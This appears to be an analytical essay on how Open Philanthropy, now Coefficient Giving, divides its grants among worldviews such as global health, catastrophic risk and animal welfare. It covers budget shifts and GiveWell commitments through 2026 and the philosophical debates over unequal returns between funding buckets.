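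Berger (2023), in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, reports that through 2022 roughly 70% of funding had gone to Global Health and Wellbeing and 30% to long-termist work. Karnofsky had expected to recommend allocating at least half of all available capital, including money saved for later, to long-termist work. His figure is not directly comparable with Berger's 30%, which covers only money already committed. Berger says that a lack of good opportunities had been the main limit on long-termist spending.

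During 2022 those opportunities grew while the available assets lost almost half their value, so money for one portfolio came more directly at the expense of the other. Open Philanthropy decided to review the division and promised a "house view" by the end of 2023. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger 2024) gave the resulting plan, which was to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, provided enough grants met a newly raised bar. Open Philanthropy would cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations from $350 million in 2022 to $100 million a year, but maintain or increase its own health and animal programmes.

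Berger gives several reasons:

- **Fewer assets.** Many health and wellbeing grants were close to the funding bar, so a small rise in the bar ruled out a lot of them. Catastrophic-risk grants varied more, and many of the best were far above it.
- **The collapse of FTX.** This cryptocurrency exchange had financed the Future Fund, another large donor to work on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to give tens of billions of dollars eventually. Its collapse in late 2022 more than halved the money Open Philanthropy expected the field to receive. Staff usually assume logarithmic returns, under which halving a field's funding doubles the value of the next dollar.
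- **Progress in AI.** Berger had come to expect larger effects from AI, and governments had become more willing to act on its risks.

These are reasons to move money towards catastrophic risks, but Berger gives no target percentage. If these risks started at their historical 30% of spending, and spending on them doubled while all other spending stayed the same, their share would reach 46%. Berger expected to revisit the division before the end of 2026.

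### Limits set by the donors

Berger also reported that Tuna and Moskovitz had become more involved, and that their views would now shape some decisions staff had recently been making alone. Later in 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" and by default would not expand into new causes in the near term. The exits affected less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area.

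The areas it left included wild animals and farmed invertebrates such as shrimp and insects. It also declined to fund research on whether digital minds could matter morally, which Open Philanthropy staff had wanted to explore. Moskovitz explained that every cause took some of his attention as well as his money. He had thought about insects for a long time and was still not convinced that money should go to them instead of to chickens, cows or pigs.

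The 2018 definition of the animal-inclusive worldview mentioned only fish, birds and mammals, so excluding shrimp and insects did not contradict it. The donors' doubts led to the exclusion, even though staff had by then found shrimp and insect grants they wanted to make. The farm animal budget did not shrink, because the money moved to other work within it. In October 2025, Good Ventures partly reversed its position and agreed to consider grants on digital minds again, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas.

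Other donors were becoming more important by then. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports that they supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, much of it for particular causes. If staff change their minds about worldviews, they still cannot move a donation for reducing lead poisoning to AI safety. Berger therefore warned that the spread of grants across causes was becoming a less reliable guide to what Open Philanthropy's leaders would choose if they were free to decide.

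### The four current worldviews

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews in place of the three from 2018:

| Current worldview | Main emphasis | Closest part of the 2018 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Global Health and Wellbeing | Evidence and measurable gains, often for the world's poorest people | Near-termist human-centric worldview and straightforward charity |
| Global Catastrophic Risk | Unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential | Long-termist worldview |
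| Animal-Inclusive | Concern for animals as well as humans | Near-termist animal-inclusive worldview |
| Scientific and Technological Progress | Improvements in discovery and innovation that build on one another | Minimum budget for scientific research |

The science bucket has changed the most. In 2018, science had its own budget mainly so that Open Philanthropy could keep expert staff. The argument for it, which Cotra called "very atheoretical" in 2021, was that science had done a great deal for humanity, so a good foundation should know how to fund it. She also mentioned economic growth as a worldview that might one day be added. Scientific progress now counts as a worldview in its own right, and the list no longer includes a separate minimum for policy work.

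The four worldviews do not match the way Coefficient Giving manages its money. In early 2026 it still had one senior manager for catastrophic risks and another for health and wellbeing, whose portfolio included the "abundance and growth" fund. It generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview, but has no precise formula.

### Faster spending in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% above the previous year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). More than $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures. Grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Berger had already admitted that the organisation had spent too slowly in this field, partly because past grants had been disappointing and senior staff were hard to hire. By early 2025, more capable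 models had made safety experiments more useful, and staff thought the main shortages were now money and talent. Berger had half expected AI progress to slow down each year, but it had not. He still warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because some teams would spend their time building organisations that could use more money later.

The largest announced increase was for GiveWell's recommendations:

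| Announced | Commitment |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | $300 million over three years |
| December 2025 | $175 million for 2026 |
| July 2026 | $1 billion for 2026, replacing the $175 million |
| November 2026 | $3.5 billion more for 2027 and 2028 |

The November figure consists of $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over two years. GiveWell will make the malaria grants itself, some through a partnership with the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes. The money takes time to spend, and by 30 November Coefficient Giving had funded $373.4 million of the $1 billion it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026.

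Coefficient Giving also lowered its bar for health and wellbeing grants in July, from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. At 1,000x, each dollar must do 1,000 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Coefficient Giving assumes that an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income, so a dollar for someone living on $500 a year counts as 100x. A grant at the new bar does about ten times as much good as giving that person the same amount in cash. For health programmes, 1,000x means saving a year of healthy life for $100, compared with $50 at the old bar.

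Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to the prospect of much more money in future, from Good Ventures and from new donors. If later donors fund many similar programmes, a dollar can save more lives now than it will then. Health organisations also need time to hire staff and enter new regions before they can use larger sums. However, much of the expected money depends on very volatile assets and may never arrive.

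Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, says the main driver of the increase was that the donors, Good Ventures, had long wanted to give faster. AI was a secondary reason. If transformative AI arrives safely and makes the world much richer, poor countries will need less help later, so a fixed sum for global health should do more good if spent soon.

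### Berger and Reid on GiveWell

Otis Reid, who runs the health and wellbeing side, disagrees with Berger about one reason for funding GiveWell. Both want the last dollar given through GiveWell to do as much good as the last dollar of Coefficient Giving's other health and wellbeing grants. Berger also thinks supporting both adds a little worldview diversification, because GiveWell mostly recommends well-tested services while Coefficient Giving's own staff often fund riskier research and policy work. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that he would count this benefit even if GiveWell's grants were slightly less cost-effective. Reid thinks the comparison of returns already accounts for this benefit.

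That comparison is uncertain. When researchers from both organisations assessed a sample of Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025, Coefficient Giving's estimates were roughly three times as high as GiveWell's. The two teams' estimates had differed by a factor of only 1.27 for the grants they examined in 2022. For GiveWell's own grants, the factor was only 1.11. Coefficient Giving decided to give both teams' judgements equal weight. This decision, along with a higher estimate of how much of GiveWell's benefit comes through health, made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better than before. Someone sceptical of risky grants could reasonably want a larger correction, and Berger's reason for keeping some money in safer grants is similar.

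The disagreement would change a decision only if GiveWell's weakest grants looked slightly worse than Coefficient Giving's. In July 2026 they looked better, because Coefficient Giving's new bar was equivalent to about 4.5x on GiveWell's scale, while GiveWell still required 6x. Reid therefore had a reason to send GiveWell more money that didn't depend on worldviews.

### What is known about the shares

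Coefficient Giving has not published a full breakdown of its spending by worldview. The 70/30 division covers only the years through 2022 and combines animals, science and human health in the larger share. A reader of Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that it did not show how the health and wellbeing money was divided between humans and animals. Readers cannot work out the full breakdown from the public grants database, because it generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. The 2025 figure for technical AI safety, about 15% of a total of just over $1 billion, excludes AI policy and biosecurity.

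The available figures still allow some comparison with 2018. Karnofsky wanted about 10% for straightforward charity then. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving expected GiveWell's recommendations to receive a little over 10% of its 2026 giving, which implied a total budget of no more than $1.75 billion. Raising GiveWell's part to $1 billion and leaving the rest unchanged would have brought its share to almost 40%. The true share of 2026 commitments is probably lower, because Moskovitz said budgets were rising in every category.

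It is harder to tell whether at least half the money will go to the long-term future. The commitments to GiveWell for 2026 to 2028 total $4.5 billion. To make up half of all commitments over those years, catastrophic-risk work would need to average more than $1.5 billion a year, nearly ten times what technical AI safety received in 2025. Karnofsky's target could still be met later, since it applied to the whole fortune rather than any three years. But neither of the 2026 announcements about GiveWell includes a new division between the worldviews.

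## The dispute over unequal returns between buckets

When each bucket has its own funding bar, the last dollar in one may do far more good than in another. Critics say the funder should move money between buckets until the returns are equal, and that keeping the buckets separate wastes money. Most versions of this objection require comparing the good done in different buckets. Nuño Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, described a kind of waste that can occur even if nobody can make that comparison.

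### Fixed budgets and missed trades

Sempere considers a funder who gives each cause the same amount every year. The grants that this funder makes and turns down imply a rough exchange rate between, say, lives saved and hens spared. Good opportunities come and go, so the rate drifts even though the funder's values stay the same. Suppose that $1 million more or less makes the following difference (the figures are invented):

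| Year | $1 million for health | $1 million for hens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 lives saved | 5 million hens spared |
| 2 | 200 lives saved | 10 million hens spared |

At the margin, the money that saves one life could instead spare about 17,000 hens in the first year and 50,000 in the second. Suppose the funder lends $1 million from the hen budget to the health budget in year 1 and returns it in year 2. Health spending then saves 300 more lives in the first year and 200 fewer in the second, while the hen campaigns spare 5 million fewer hens in the first year and 10 million more in the second. Over the two years, the same total spending saves 100 more lives and spares 5 million more hens. Supporters of both causes should therefore accept the loan, regardless of how much they value a hen.

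The waste comes more from the annual budgets than from the buckets. A commenter on Sempere's post pointed out that a funder with only one worldview would waste money in the same way if it spent a fixed sum every year. In the example, health would gain the same 100 lives by spending $1 million of its own second-year money a year early, and the hen campaigns would gain the same 5 million hens by waiting. Karnofsky's 2018 plan divided capital and let staff save a bucket's money for later, so in principle it avoids most of the problem. But he also wanted stable budgets so that specialists could plan, and more of the waste returns as budgets become more stable.

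Deals between worldviews can help when a bucket cannot shift its own spending over time. Philosopher Harry Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* treats a person's moral theories as property owners. Each theory owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in it, and can trade with the others. In one example, two equally credible theories share 100 units of money now and another 100 later, and neither can save. The first theory's favourite cause is available only now, and the second's only later. If they split the money equally both times, each achieves 750 units of good by its own standards. If the first controls all the money now and the second controls all of it later, each achieves 1,100.

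Sempere expected this answer and calls such trades a hack, because the exchange rate would depend on arbitrary matters such as who bargained hardest. He thinks a donor would probably do better to decide directly how much each kind of good is worth, but concedes that nobody can yet do this well. He describes estimates as fairly advanced for global health, at an early stage for animals and very rudimentary for speculative long-termist work.

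Loans between buckets also require trust. The same commenter imagined supporters of AI safety becoming more alarmed every year and borrowing increasing amounts from the farm animal budget, promising to repay when their alarm subsides, which might never happen. One purpose of a separate animal budget is to protect that money in case the worries about AI are badly mistaken, so its supporters cannot rely on the borrowers' forecasts. Both sides could agree in advance on predictions that would determine when to repay, but somebody would have to work them out.

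Lloyd's theory poses another problem for the fairness agreements that Karnofsky and Cotra favoured. He thinks past evidence or credences should not govern what people do now. If a donor loses confidence in a theory, its claims under old deals should shrink. If the donor learns new facts, the deals should be those the theories would have made had they known those facts. A fairness agreement instead holds worldviews to a bargain they would have struck in ignorance. Lloyd nevertheless credits Karnofsky's posts with anticipating some of his own ideas.

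A loan between buckets would not benefit both if the imbalance in returns never changed. If the money needed to save one human life could help 17,000 hens in every year, the health bucket could gain only at the hens' expense, however strange that ratio looked. A critic who calls the split wasteful therefore has to say how much a hen matters compared with a person.

### Hen campaigns against global health

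In a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ariel Simnegar argued that Open Philanthropy should raise animal welfare's share of its near-termist giving from an average of 17% a year to a majority over several years. Using Rethink Priorities' moral weights, Simnegar estimated that the average hen campaign does about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities. If further campaigns were only a tenth as effective as the average, they would still do about 100 times as much good per dollar as those charities. Open Philanthropy had given Rethink Priorities $315,500 for the moral weights research in 2021, partly to help it decide how to divide money between worldviews.

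These weights assume that only pleasure and pain matter for welfare, and that a unit of welfare counts equally in any species. Simnegar argues that the conclusion holds even if either assumption is dropped. If pleasure and pain are only 1% of what matters, or if human welfare counts 100 times as much as the same amount of animal welfare, the campaigns still come out 10 times better. But this calculation uses the average figure of 1,000. With a figure of 100, either change would make the two causes equal, and both together would make health 100 times better. Simnegar finds such extreme views implausible, partly because of how people treat their own pain. Patients with chronic musculoskeletal pain, for example, said they would accept a one-in-five chance of death for a cure.

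The essay also accuses Open Philanthropy of inconsistency, because AI risk was controversial too, yet it received most of the long-termist money in 2017, 2019 and 2021. This comparison is weaker than it looks. AI and biosecurity compete within one bucket by one standard, and the dispute is over whether hens and people should compete in that way.

Emily Oehlsen, who led health and wellbeing grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, replied that staff had tried to equalise returns within human-centred work and within animal work, but not between them. She put the gap at the margin "within one order of magnitude, not three". The 2016 figure of 200 hens per dollar came from a quick calculation based on early successes, and Open Philanthropy had since funded many of the best opportunities. It now thought the next animal grant was about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in the analysis Simnegar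 used. That reduces the gap from 1,000-fold to 200-fold, so Open Philanthropy's other assumptions must reduce it by a further factor of at least 20 to reach 10-fold or less. It gave animals lower moral weights than Rethink Priorities did, and it assumed a smaller difference between good and bad lives. As Oehlsen understood it, the 1,000-fold figure would make 0.85 years of better conditions for one hen as valuable as a year of human life.

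Oehlsen regarded a tenfold gap as within the margin of error. She did not publish the weights. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether it should equalise returns between people and animals. If it became confident that it should, and still found large differences, she expected it to change the buckets' shares after giving staff plenty of notice.

Even a tenfold gap in the good done by the next dollar could justify Simnegar's proposal. Under the logarithmic returns that Open Philanthropy's staff usually assume, the best shares are proportional to current spending multiplied by the good that the next dollar does. If animals receive 17% and the next dollar for them does ten times as much good, the weights are 170 for animals and 83 for people, which gives animals 67% of the money. Animals would get half if the next dollar for them did about five times as much good. This calculation assumes that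 Open Philanthropy is the only funder in both fields. Because it supplies a small part of global health spending, moving its money would do little to raise returns there, so the best share for animals could be higher still. Uncertainty about the gap is a good reason to pay for research and change budgets slowly, but a funder that aims to be risk-neutral should still take the best estimate into account.

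The moral weights are also in dispute. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on Simnegar's essay, objected that Rethink Priorities measures animals against a fixed human value, which is one side of the two envelopes problem. He thinks moral weight might grow with the amount of computation in a brain, which could make an elephant matter millions of times more than a fruit fly. His objection is that a fixed human value makes this possibility count for almost nothing. Rethink Priorities' team answered that the relationship could also be the reverse, because more intelligent animals may need less intense pain to guide their behaviour. Shulman still favoured more animal grants at the margin because so few other donors make them.

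A year later, Simnegar returned to the subject in *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin* (2024), where AW is animal welfare and GH is global health. Simnegar wrote that Open Philanthropy was funding global health about six times as much as animal welfare, and that it had not said how much weight it gave to pleasure and pain, how much more it valued human welfare simply for being human, or what would change its mind. Simnegar also noted that Oehlsen had not said which side of the gap was better, and took this as a hint that animal welfare was still ahead.

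One commenter on the follow-up defended the buckets as a way to stop the funder from relying on comparisons with such wide margins of error. The commenter added that the effect of another $100,000 of malaria nets is fairly predictable, while a small campaign group may run out of willing companies or provoke the meat industry as it grows. Another reader replied that setting any budget means comparing the causes, so the funder may as well do it openly. That is a good reason to publish the numbers, but it does not settle how closely the budgets should follow them.

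### Chappell's replacement worldviews

The philosopher Richard Chappell (2024), in *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking*, accepts worldview diversification but doubts that the worldviews on Open Philanthropy's list can justify its actual grants. He thinks the human-centric near-termist bucket has to rest on the claim that animals matter less because of their species, and that few people should find this plausible on reflection. Near-termism without that claim could require a funder to put shrimp before poor people. He proposes three other buckets:

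- **Pure suffering reduction:** work that relieves suffering in any species, including most animal welfare grants.
- **Reliable global capacity growth:** work that makes people healthier and more capable, with lasting benefits for everyone else. This would include global health.
- **High-impact long shots:** speculative work with very high stakes, such as preventing extinction.

The choice between these buckets depends on how much a funder trusts explicit calculations, and on how much good people do for others when their own lives improve. Chappell thinks it is much more reasonable to be unsure about these questions than about whether a being's species matters. His scheme would also make some human causes compete with animal welfare, such as care for the dying and pain relief for fetuses, because they reduce suffering but do little for global capacity.

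Chappell calls the scheme conservative in practice, but Rohin Shah, in a comment, doubted that it would produce anything like the current health grants. Shah argued that a funder who wanted to build capacity would choose people by how much they could later contribute, and so might leave out those in extreme poverty. Such a funder would also spend more on education, and would either give up its focus on infant deaths or start encouraging births as well. Chappell replied that saving a life is so much cheaper in poor countries that the lower cost probably outweighs any difference in what people later contribute. He did not object to funding education or higher birth rates, but he knew of no proven cheap way to raise births and recalled that GiveWell had looked for good education programmes without success.

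His answer on cost is reasonable, but it does not show that GiveWell's charities are the best way to build capacity. GiveWell looks for the cheapest immediate gains in health and income, and Simnegar thinks it would be surprising if the same charities also had the best long-run effects. Those effects may not be good if animals are counted, since the number of farmed fish has grown nearly tenfold since 1990. Chappell himself calls for more research on the long-run effects.

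The scheme also leaves out the reason many people donate to global health, which is simply that saving someone's life is good. One commenter wanted a separate bucket for this. Chappell saw no principled basis for valuing a saved life beyond the welfare it gives the person and that person's contribution to others.

Chappell's criticism fits the label "human-only" better than it fits Karnofsky's 2018 definition. Under that definition, people could hold the human-centric view because they distrusted guesses about animal minds, which is close to Chappell's own question about trusting calculations. The current Global Health and Wellbeing worldview, which emphasizes evidence, is also closer to his idea of reliability. But Chappell would let scientific research and economic growth compete with global health for the same money if they proved reliable enough, whereas Coefficient Giving treats scientific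 progress as a separate worldview.

### Dividing money without a common scale

Berger gave the intuitive case for buckets in an interview with Wiblin. He described the internal logic of many causes as "a little bit totalizing". Multiplying probabilities by values tends to give farmed chickens either all of the funding or none, and Berger preferred to give them some. Wiblin remarked that it had proved hard to find a rigorous philosophical basis for this preference.

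Coefficient Giving now looks for that basis in incommensurability. It says its worldviews disagree about what kind of thing matters, so even the value of saving a human life cannot serve as a common unit for comparing them. Someone who values reciprocity and social bonds may think that simply adding up welfare misses what is distinctively bad about human suffering. The organization gives this disagreement as its reason for dividing money among worldviews by credibility, and accepts that it "will fail to maximize impact by any single standard". It acknowledges that incommensurability is a controversial philosophical position.

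Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, offer a theory that fits this practice, and name Moskovitz and Tuna as donors who appear to follow it. Suppose someone has 60% credence in a moral theory that favours deworming and 40% in one that favours soup kitchens, and that under each theory the favoured option does five times as much good per dollar as the other. If the theories share a scale and returns do not diminish, maximising expected value means giving all the money to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues would divide it 60 to 40, and depart from that split only when every theory favours a change. For example, a donor might be split between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. Equal gifts to fertility treatment and contraception would cancel out, so both theories favour funding malaria nets instead.

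This method needs no exchange rate between theories. It also prevents a theory with enormous stakes from dominating the allocation, because multiplying all of a theory's stakes by ten does not change the bargain. However, Karnofsky wanted worldviews with higher stakes to receive more than their credence alone would give them. Proportional division removes that adjustment unless the worldviews can trade influence over different decisions.

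Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, are less convinced. They apply a standard bargaining formula to a donor torn between poverty and animal welfare. Under some assumptions, the formula favours splitting the money in proportion to the donor's credences, but it ranks tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to the winning cause just as highly. Few people who want to split their donations would accept the coin toss. The formula can also give different answers depending on whether the donor treats several choices separately or as one, much as Sempere's funder gets different results from annual budgets and from a two-year plan. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a version of maximising expected value in the 2019 draft, but they leave the question open in the published version (2024).

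How much good is lost by dividing money according to credibility depends on whose standard one uses. By Simnegar's hundredfold estimate, each $1 million kept in global health gives up as much good as another $99 million of health grants would do. Coefficient Giving can answer that this estimate assumes a common scale. But the shares are then very hard to test, because even a huge measured difference in returns would not show that they were wrong. Trades like the one in Sempere's example need no common scale, so this answer does not justify missing them.

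Incommensurability also fits poorly with the expected-value argument of 2016, which Coefficient Giving still uses as a second defence. The ten-worldview example adds up good across worldviews, so it makes sense only if they share a scale. A funder unsure whether such a scale exists can consistently hold one argument in case it does and the other in case it does not. But Coefficient Giving uses incommensurability to support the expected-value argument. It admits that this argument is weaker when one worldview looks overwhelmingly better, then cites incommensurability as the reason to think that none does. If the worldviews share no scale, however, they cannot be close in value either. The two arguments would also lead to different shares, since expected value depends on what the next dollar achieves and the current rule depends on credibility.

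Chappell (2026), in *The train to crazy town*, avoids this conflict by defending diversification as a safeguard against bad reasoning. He accepts that an ideal agent might do best by maximising expected value across moral theories. But real people make mistakes in long arguments and cannot detect them from the inside, so he would divide the money among credible worldviews and spend each share by that worldview's standards. If a worldview turns out to be nonsense, only its share is wasted. This defence does not depend on incommensurability, and it comes close to Karnofsky's original distrust of the multiplication.

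However, Chappell also says that someone who wants society to spread its money across causes may do best to give everything to one that others neglect. A commenter suggested that this might apply to Coefficient Giving, because even $1.18 billion a year is only 0.001% of the world's annual output. In 2018 Karnofsky considered giving more to worldviews that other philanthropists neglect, but Coefficient Giving states its rule only in terms of credibility.
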